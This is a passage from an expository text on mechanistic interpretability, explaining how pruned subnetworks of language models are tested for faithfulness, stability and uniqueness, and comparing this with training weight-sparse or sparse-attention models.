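| Random subnetworks | Repeats the sufficiency and necessity tests on random subnetworks with the same number of parts in each layer | The result depends on the chosen parts, not just on how many there are or which layers they are in |
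| New prompts | Uses prompts that played no part in the search, including rewordings | The search didn't just fit quirks of its own prompts |
| Prompt-by-prompt agreement | Compares the subnetwork with the full model on each prompt, including prompts the full model gets wrong | The match isn't an average of opposite errors |

No single test is enough to show that an explanation is faithful. For example, removing a whole early layer would ruin almost any answer, so that layer would pass the necessity test for almost any task, even though it couldn't produce the answer alone.

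### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually report sufficiency with the score $F$ from the earlier curve of subnetwork sizes. $F$ is the subnetwork's gain over the fully ablated model, divided by the full model's gain over that same baseline. A score of 0 means the subnetwork does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model.

Suppose the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" is 3.5 in the full model, 2.9 in the subnetwork and 0.5 with everything ablated. The score is

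$$\frac{2.9-0.5}{3.5-0.5} = \frac{2.4}{3.0} = 0.80$$

The subtraction matters because the ablated model may already prefer "John". If its logit difference were 2.5, the same subnetwork would score only 0.40, compared with 0.83 without the subtraction. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their 26 heads without this subtraction.

An average score can hide serious failures. For example, the full and ablated models might have logit differences of 3.5 and 0.5 on every prompt, while the subnetwork's is 5.3 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. The subnetwork scores 1.6 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is again 0.80. But it doesn't explain the model's answer on any prompt, because it greatly exaggerates the preference for "John" on half of them and does no better than the ablated model on the rest.

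Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for the subnetwork of Wang and colleagues varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores are less alarming than they look. When the replacement values come from an altered prompt, ablating everything gives the full model's output on that prompt. The denominator is then the change in the model's preference between the two prompts, which is sometimes close to zero. If the denominator is 0.1 and the numerator is 0.5, the score is 5, although the subnetwork is only 0.4 away from the full model. With a denominator of 5 and a numerator of 4, the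 score looks better, at 0.8, but the subnetwork is 1 away from the full model.

Wu and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with a separate subnetwork for each sentence. One sentence's score was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1. The worst scores came mostly from sentences with a small denominator, where the actual gap between the subnetwork and the full model tended to be smaller than usual. Single-prompt scores also fluctuated as the subnetwork grew. The sentence that scored about 20 away from ideal was only 0.27 away with 31 connections, but about 80 away at one larger size. To avoid picking a size that happens to score well, they suggest using the worst score at the chosen size or any larger one.

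This explains the outliers, but scores of 1.6 and 0 are still a problem on prompts where the full model has a clear preference. Plotting the subnetwork's logit difference against the full model's, with one point per prompt, shows both problems without any division.

When denominators are small, it also matters whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. For the two prompts above, summing the numerators and denominators first gives 4.5/5.1, or 0.88, while averaging the two scores gives 2.9. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the indirect-object task, where averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave a substantially higher result than the published method.

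### How small choices change published scores

Miller and colleagues also varied other details of the test on the same subnetwork. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages over altered sentences and treated a head at different word positions as separate units.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut individual connections instead of replacing whole outputs | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
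| Take replacement values from one altered sentence instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs |
| Ignore word positions | Lower |
| Average over more altered sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first, as in the apple sentence | Higher than with the other order |

The result for connections is especially problematic because Wang and colleagues described their subnetwork in terms of connections, so cutting connections tests their proposal most closely. A score well above 100% means that the subnetwork puts the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the full model does. If Wang and colleagues had tested their subnetwork this way, they might have been less confident in it or chosen different parts.

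A second example is Pythia-2.8B, an open model that can recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When all its internal values were replaced with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they were replaced with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values favor a wrong answer. A published subnetwork for this task also scored 0% with the second kind of replacement, but did far better with averages. The subnetwork was only meant to show where the model recalls the sport, so the 0% doesn't refute it, but that score would be badly misleading as a general measure of quality.

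A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows the ablation method, and comparing scores from two papers is risky unless the methods match. Miller and colleagues say that a subnetwork described as a set of connections should be tested by cutting connections, and that if the description specifies word positions, the test should use them too. The best replacement value, however, depends on whether the explanation should cover why the model produces a name at all or only why it prefers "John" to "Mary".

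### Statistical tests on six subnetworks

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned sufficiency, necessity and minimality into statistical tests and applied them to six known subnetworks. Two came from Tracr, which translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates what share of the tokens are "x". Researchers had found the other four in trained models. In very small transformers, one continues a repeated sequence (induction) and another completes the description of a Python function (docstring). In GPT-2 small, one identifies indirect objects and another chooses a later year.

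They used three strict tests:

- Equivalence, a test of sufficiency: on a random prompt, the subnetwork should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence, a test of necessity: once the subnetwork is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, they added random paths to the subnetwork and then cut one of the new connections, at least 1,000 times per task.

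| | Two Tracr programs | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Both subnetworks from GPT-2 small failed every test. They failed minimality by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the subnetwork for indirect objects and about 50% from the one for later years with little effect, so an explanation that names every connection in either subnetwork includes many that it doesn't need.

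The equivalence test can reject a subnetwork that closely matches the full model and accept one that doesn't. A subnetwork whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the full model's would fail because it is lower on every prompt. The subnetwork that scored 1.6 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half would pass because it beats the full model on exactly half of them. Passing the equivalence or independence test also shows only that the researchers found no clear evidence against the subnetwork. With few prompts, even a poor subnetwork could pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

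#### Comparison with random subnetworks

The same subnetworks did much better against random ones. Shi and colleagues built 100 random subnetworks at each size by joining random paths from the input to the output. Both subnetworks from GPT-2 small matched the full model better than at least 90% of the random ones, even when the random ones contained 90% of the model's connections. A random subnetwork of that size probably still lacks some important connections. This is strong evidence that the two subnetworks contain relevant connections, even if they also contain some unnecessary ones.

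The tests of necessity were harder to interpret. For all four subnetworks from trained models, removing the subnetwork did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from the rest of its model. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring subnetwork was no longer clearly more damaging. In GPT-2 small, replacing only the subnetwork's values with values from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing every value in the model. This is probably because replacing every value gives the model's ordinary output on the altered prompt, whereas replacing only some of them mixes values from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, which sets the values to zero instead. A large drop in performance after removing a subnetwork is therefore not enough to show that the subnetwork is a good explanation.

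These random subnetworks matched the real ones in size but not in how their connections were spread across layers. That difference can matter a lot. Eswar and colleagues found that random rows did as well as rows chosen by one importance score when both came from the same layers. A fair control for a subnetwork of heads has the same number of heads in each layer as that subnetwork.

A subnetwork found for an unrelated task is another useful control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares subnetworks for six tasks by their overlap, which is the number of components two subnetworks share divided by the number in at least one of them. In the Gemma-2 models, with one scoring method and relatively large components, the overlap between any two tasks was between 0.62 and 1. The subnetworks for indirect objects and Boolean logic were identical, so they can't explain what is specific to either task.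 When the components were neurons, the overlap between tasks was at most 0.12.

### New wordings and repeated searches

An explanation is straightforward to test on new prompts of the same kind but harder to test on rewordings, because the model may process them differently. Wu and colleagues found a separate subnetwork in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the subnetworks shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups.

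A subnetwork that fails on a rewording may still correctly explain the model's decision on the original sentence. To check, the researcher can search for a new subnetwork on the rewording and test both subnetworks on both sentences. If each works only on its own sentence, the model probably uses different parts for the two wordings. If the original subnetwork also fails on new sentences phrased like the original, the search probably overfitted to its prompts.

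Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete subnetwork for a whole task, because a task can be worded in any number of ways. They describe a case where relying on an incomplete subnetwork would lead to a serious mistake. A subnetwork that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence made the model more likely to choose a singular verb when they used it to intervene on another sentence.

Repeating the search on different sets of prompts shows how much the explanation depends on the prompts chosen. One way to do this is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and runs the whole search again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for each task, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.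 They also repeated the search on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts where the subnetwork's answer differed from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

If two subnetworks have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72. The paraphrase results leave out subject-verb agreement, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

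Part of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effect of cutting each connection in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half of its average size. When they used a quick gradient estimate instead, the variation was often larger than the average. The search then keeps or cuts each connection based on these noisy scores, so a tiny change in a score can change the subnetwork.

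But many of these subnetworks were bad explanations. For indirect objects in the chat version of Llama, different settings gave subnetworks of only 3 to 12 connections, whose answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of the prompts. They would have failed a sufficiency test, so their instability is weak evidence of how much good explanations vary. In such a small subnetwork, a single change also greatly reduces the overlap. Replacing one of three connections lowers it to 0.5.

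The researchers tentatively suggest calling a subnetwork stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. That seems a reasonable standard for an explanation that identifies individual connections, but only after the subnetwork has passed the sufficiency test.

A better score can remove some of the noise. Integrated gradients gives equal weight to the gradient at each step from the altered prompt to the original. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second, and the output rises by 1 for each unit up to 3 and then stays level. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 2. The new method gives

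$$3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 3$$

which is the actual rise. With four separate sets of 1,000 prompts per task, its subnetworks overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more. It didn't remove the differences between templates.

### Testing the method on models with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the right explanation for a trained language model's decisions, so researchers can't check a subnetwork against it. They can instead run the whole pruning procedure on a Tracr model, where the right explanation is the program the model was compiled from, and see whether the procedure finds the parts that carry out that program.

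Even when a model's algorithm is known, the correct subnetwork can depend on the type of ablation. In the Tracr model that calculates the share of "x" tokens, one connection carries only the position of each token. Setting it to zero destroys this information, so the subnetwork must include the connection. Replacing it with a value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the subnetwork can leave it out. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods that relied on values from other prompts, but compared the results with the subnetwork that is correct for zero ablation, and all three methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead used the subnetwork that is correct for replacement with values from other prompts, and adapted two of the methods to work with connections. All three then recovered the known subnetwork perfectly,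 both in this model and in the Tracr model that reverses a sequence.

Tracr models are tiny, and their weights don't come from training. *InterpBench* (2024) offers a more realistic test with 85 transformers whose heads and feed-forward layers were trained to play the same roles as the matching parts of Tracr models. It also includes a model with 6 layers of 4 heads that learned a simplified version of GPT-2 small's indirect-object mechanism. People still chose these mechanisms, which are probably tidier than those that develop in ordinary training. A pruning method that can't find them is hard to trust on GPT-2, but finding them is only modest evidence that the method will work there.

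### When several subnetworks pass

Passing these tests doesn't mean that no other subnetwork would pass too. Two subnetworks $A$ and $B$ both keep the output within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every test prompt $x$,

$$|m_A(x) - m_{\text{full}}(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |m_B(x) - m_{\text{full}}(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the tolerance is 0.5, subnetworks with differences of 3.2 and 3.7 both pass the sufficiency test, even if they have no connections in common. This is called non-uniqueness, and the test alone can't show which subnetwork is the better explanation.

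Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such pairs on purpose. They trained a mask over GPT-2's connections to find one subnetwork, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. They set removed connections to zero and required only that the model still choose the right answer. For indirect objects, they found these two:

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
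|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subnetworks share 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random subnetworks of these sizes would share about 46, or 1.9%. In the eight other tests, mostly of grammar, pairs of subnetworks overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every subnetwork had an accuracy above 91%.

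They then ran the search 20 times for each task. For indirect objects, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one subnetwork and only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting points, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one subnetwork and 20 appeared in all of them.

Other search methods gave different subnetworks too. ACDC's result changed when Chen and colleagues tested the heads within each layer in a different order, as happened with the redundant heads in the earlier toy example. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, ACDC's subnetworks averaged about 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in every run.

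#### How different the subnetworks really are

Accuracy is a loose criterion, so different subnetworks can pass it more easily. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning and rewarded only the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two runs was 6.4%, compared with 34.0% when they rewarded matching the full model's whole output. Much of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from using such a loose criterion, although the explanation is still far from unique under the stricter one.

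A and B are also less independent than their overlap suggests. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, but the remaining model does no better than guessing. If B were a complete second mechanism, we would expect the model to keep working. Either the 96 shared connections are vital to both subnetworks, or other parts of the model interfere with B when A is gone. Chen and colleagues argue that both mechanisms are active in normal runs, but showing that each one works with everything else set to zero can't establish that.

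Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 runs, but 20 unrelated searches would almost never agree on even one. Those 11 alone gave an accuracy of over 90%, so the subnetworks seem to have a common core. Chen and colleagues narrowed this core to three connections, which gave an accuracy of 86.7%. These run from the input to the first feed-forward layer, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output.

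They deny that this core is essential. When they banned all three connections, they found no subnetwork that was more than 80% accurate on the full set of sentences. But when they treated the two orders of names as separate tasks, they found good subnetworks for each order without the core. The core may therefore be necessary for a single small mechanism that handles both orders, but not for the answer to any particular sentence.

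The three-connection subnetwork may also work differently from the full model. Its head appears to be one of the two that *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues) describes as lowering the logits of names they attend to. With so few connections left, the head gets no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly. "Mary" occurs twice in the apple sentence and would get about twice as much attention as "John", so the head would lower the logit of "Mary" more. The subnetwork would then choose "John", even though the same head usually makes "John" less likely in the full model. If this is right, the subnetwork is sufficient but misleading as an explanation of the full model's answer.

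Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that different subnetworks can be equally accurate, but it assumes that two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output. The evidence that this happens in real models comes from their experiments.

#### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every subnetwork of a tiny network, which nobody can do for GPT-2. The tiny network has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that gave the right answer every time.

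They then tried to explain what the units in each subnetwork do by treating each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 different sets of gates fitted each subnetwork perfectly, for a total of 45,543 explanations. These explanations can describe quite different procedures. For example, one set of gates could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another could check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

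As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In part of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 working subnetworks.

These totals probably exaggerate the problem, since adding a harmless connection to a working subnetwork creates another working subnetwork. The networks are also tiny and do very simple tasks, so we can't apply the numbers to language models. Méloux, Portet and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

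An explanation is non-identifiable when even unlimited data couldn't single it out from the alternatives. This differs from the instability in the bootstrap tests, some of which would go away with more prompts or better scores. If repeated searches still disagree after both improvements, non-identifiability becomes a more likely cause.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Non-uniqueness may not matter for some purposes, such as editing a model, where any sufficient set of components that reliably changes the model's behaviour may be good enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind over *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which warns that an intervention can work through a hidden pathway. Defenders of the criticised method replied that it still predicts and controls what the model does.

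Someone editing a model to strengthen a behaviour may need only a sufficient set of components. Removing that set won't remove the behaviour if the model can produce it another way, so someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to test whether the set is necessary. In both cases, the edit has to work on new wordings.

A claim about the mechanism, such as "the model chose 'John' because of these heads", needs more evidence because it describes what happened in the full model. If two subnetworks, A and B, are both sufficient, a researcher can test them by cutting the connections unique to each in turn, while leaving the rest of the model running. If cutting A's connections changes the answer in the predicted way and cutting B's has no effect, A is the better explanation, provided self-repair isn't hiding B's contribution. If cutting either set changes the answer, neither subnetwork is the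 whole explanation.

When two different subnetworks both seem to explain a decision, one extra unit is a weak reason to reject the larger one, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues point out. They suggest stricter standards, such as accounting for all of the model's internal states, giving a causal reason for leaving any part out, and combining several kinds of test. They also note that scientists sometimes accept more than one explanation, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. But those two versions predict the same result for every experiment, while two subnetworks often predict different effects from cutting a particular connection.

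Chen and colleagues still think pruning finds meaningful mechanisms, but they think each result should be treated as one of several possible results. A researcher can repeat the search, keep the subnetworks that pass the tests, and report how often each component appears. A head that appears in 19 of 20 subnetworks deserves more confidence than one that appears in 3.

When a check fails, the kind of failure often suggests what to try next:

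| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The score is well above 1 | Pruning removed parts that worked against the answer | Search again, rewarding a match with the full model's output |
| The average is good but prompts vary widely | Opposite errors, or denominators near zero | Plot the two logit differences for each prompt |
| The subnetwork is sufficient but not necessary | Another route, or self-repair | Remove it together with parts that respond to its loss |
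| It is necessary but not sufficient | The search missed a step | Restore outside parts one at a time |
| Random parts from the same layers do as well | The layers matter more than the chosen parts | Try a smaller subnetwork, or name only the layers |
| It fails on rewordings | The search fitted its prompts, or the model uses other parts | Find a subnetwork for the rewording and test both on both wordings |
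| It passes with only one replacement value | Distribution shift, or information that is the same in every prompt | Compare several replacements and find the parts that account for the difference |
| Repeated searches disagree | Noisy scores, or several sufficient subnetworks | Use more prompts, then cut the parts that differ in the full model |

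## Pruning after training or training a sparse model

Pruning starts from a trained model that nobody designed to be easy to understand. Researchers can instead train a new model whose parts are easier to follow, or retrain an existing one to make it simpler. These alternatives can give much smaller subnetworks, but they take more compute and usually explain a different model from the one people already use.

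### The case against explaining finished models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and similar users should choose models they can understand directly. If an explanation always matched what the original model computes, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users may not know which cases make up the other 10%.

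Rudin also warns that an explanation can predict a model's outputs while using different information from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern from those two factors alone. Rudin would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

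Cynthia Rudin argues that people don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that uses more than 130 factors. Most of her evidence comes from data of this kind, with a modest number of meaningful variables.

Her argument applies only partly to pruning. She defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the original, whereas a subnetwork is made of the original's own parts, which a researcher can switch off in the original. An explanation of one answer doesn't have to match the model everywhere. A subnetwork could correctly explain why GPT-2 small chose "John" in the apple sentence even if it were useless for a question about chemistry. But her warning about different information applies fully. The three-connection subnetwork that Chen and colleagues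 found usually chose the right name, but probably did so in a different way from the full model.

Defenders of post-hoc methods can also reply that the deployed model is the one that needs explaining. If a bank's model has refused someone a loan, a new model with readable rules can explain only its own decisions. Rudin's position implies that the bank shouldn't have used the first model. That is good advice for a bank choosing a model, but it doesn't help the person who has already been refused. The advice also assumes that a readable model can do the job. Readable models apparently can predict rearrest well enough, but nobody has built one that writes and answers questions as well as the leading language models.

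### Keeping the output but changing the computation

Pruning can change how a network combines information even when it leaves accuracy intact. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this by splitting a network's output into the effects of groups of words or image patches, which they call interactions. An AND interaction has an effect only when every member of the group is visible, and an OR interaction has an effect when at least one is.

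Researchers find the interactions between words by hiding different combinations of words and recording the output each time. As with pairs of heads, an AND interaction between two words is their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. If the score is 0 with neither word, 1 with either word alone and 5 with both, the interaction adds 3.

Interactions of one to three words count as low-order, and larger ones as high-order. The following invented example has five words, $a$ to $e$, and pruning removes two high-order interactions.

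| | Original network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $a$ and $b$ together | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ together | 2 | 0 |
| Effect of $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ together | −2 | 0 |
| Score with every word visible | 3 | 3 |
| Score with $a$ hidden | −2 | 0 |

The two networks give the whole sentence the same score because the removed effects cancel out. They disagree as soon as someone hides $a$.

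Li and colleagues found this pattern when they gradually pruned two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19. Accuracy stayed at about 92% until they had removed roughly 15% of the parameters from ResNet-56 and 60% from VGG-19. By then, only about 30% of the high-order interactions remained, weighted by strength, compared with 82% of the low-order ones. The effects of the removed interactions almost completely cancelled each other out. With more pruning, most of the low-order interactions disappeared too, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among the ten classes. Pruning beyond that point changed little because hardly any interactions were left.

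These three phases come only from the two image classifiers. The study also covers six larger image models and four language models: LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In these models, Li and colleagues skipped a single block or removed a random 3% to 15% of the dimensions of the internal state. Removals that they classed as doing little damage preserved about 70% of the low-order interactions and 15% of the high-order ones. More harmful removals preserved about 40% and 10%.

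"Little damage" understates the harm allowed in the language models, though. Their loss could rise by nearly 0.6 to 1.0, depending on the model, which would multiply perplexity by about 1.8 to 2.7. The evidence that pruning can change interactions without affecting performance is therefore much stronger for the image classifiers.

High-order interactions are also sensitive to tiny changes in the output, so some of the apparent losses may be noise. Li and colleagues calculate interactions entirely from outputs on partly hidden inputs, so their results can't show which heads or neurons began to work differently. But the results suggest that anyone pruning to explain an answer could usefully hide some words of the prompt and check whether the subnetwork and the full model still agree.

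### Training a weight-sparse transformer

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small OpenAI models in which most weights are zero. The sparsest keep about one weight in 1,000. Neurons in these models have only a few connections, while those in an ordinary, dense model can read from every part of the residual stream. Having fewer connections gives neurons less opportunity to mix several concepts or to spread one concept over many places.

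The models resemble GPT-2 but are trained only on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They start with a dense model and usually reduce the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest subnetwork with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The components they mask are much smaller than heads: individual neurons, individual numbers inside a head's calculation, and individual places where a layer reads from or writes to the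 residual stream.

Each gate in the mask is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open) throughout training, so none needs rounding at the end. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. They also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues but couldn't get better results.

Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, replacing each removed component's activation with its average over the training text rather than over the task's own prompts. They prefer this to using values from a matching altered prompt. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds text or a set, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Values from the other prompt would preserve that name, so the subnetwork could omit the parts that copy it.

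#### How small and how clear the subnetworks are

At any given task loss, subnetworks from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Ablating only the subnetwork severely damaged performance, so the subnetworks were necessary as well as sufficient.

The subnetwork for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. Together, these components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections are not included in this explanation.

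Another subnetwork determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes from this. A very long nested list should dilute the average and lead to one bracket too few, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should lead to one too many. Both mistakes occurred, and even the unpruned model made the mistake on long lists. Correctly predicting these mistakes is better evidence than matching a right answer, because a subnetwork that worked differently from the full model would be unlikely to predict its unusual mistakes.

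These examples are probably clearer than average. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three subnetworks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions.

#### What sparse training costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. An H100 processor can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the more flexible circuits that suit scattered weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

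When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the subnetworks smaller but worsened the model's predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gave both smaller subnetworks and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues have not kept the subnetworks easy to understand in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this limit and the high training cost as unsolved problems. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but not that of the best current models.

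Dense models may also need less simplification than this approach assumes. Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for explanations as sparse autoencoder features, although that doesn't mean each neuron has a single meaning.

#### Whether the sparse subnetworks are faithful

Subnetworks still need testing when a model is trained with few connections. This study trains the mask for right answers rather than agreement with the full model, so the mask could drop parts that push towards a wrong answer. The pruned models were also often badly calibrated, with probabilities that were too high or too low. The researchers corrected this by rescaling and shifting the final logits, but say it is unclear whether that step is justified in general.

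Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their subnetworks don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace the value of every supposedly irrelevant component with its value on randomly chosen other text, and swap values that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, neither change should affect performance. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned subnetworks don't reflect the models' "true computations".

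Other researchers have studied the sparse models without pruning them to a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, report a larger study from the Weightpedia project. For each feed-forward weight they tested, they had a language model write a short program describing the places in a text where removing the weight changed predictions most. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the program said it mattered, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

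$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it at the predicted places leaves an increase of 0.002, recovery is 0.8. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 0.25, and the program picked out no more than half of the text.

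On new text, descriptions reliably passed for 15.0% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories. The figures were 1.5% for a dense version of Drori's model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, a small dense language model. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, which probably made them harder to describe. Sparse training clearly helped, but most non-zero weights still had no reliable short description. From a description that passes, we learn only when a weight matters, not what it does there.

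Sparse models can also help researchers test methods for finding subnetworks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. The models range from fully dense to 90% sparse, with three training runs at each of five sparsity levels. This lets the researchers see how sparsity itself affects claims about circuits.

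### Linking a sparse model to an existing dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match a four-layer dense model, with a translator, called a bridge, before every attention and feed-forward part. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's internal state into the sparse model's, and the other converts it back. During training, some runs start in one model and finish in the other, and their output has to stay close to the dense model's. This encourages the two models to match in their internal states at every layer as well as in their answers.

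In the sparse model, the researchers found a component that records the type of quotation mark. They translated a change from "double" to "single" into the dense model, and the dense model's probability of closing the text with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both components by hand, and the dense model was small. The tests suggest that the dense model's answer depends on information similar to what the sparse component records, but they don't show that the dense model calculates it the same way. To save compute, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model only on a narrow range of important text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

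### Making attention sparse after training

A less expensive option is to simplify an existing model's attention. In an ordinary attention head, every token takes at least a little information from every earlier token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each of these links and continue to train the model. The gate from token $j$ to token $i$ opens with probability

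$$P(A_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head already uses to decide how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L \le \tau$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $L$ is the loss on ordinary text and $\tau$ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. While the loss is below $\tau$, the pressure to close gates grows. When the loss is too high, the pressure eases.

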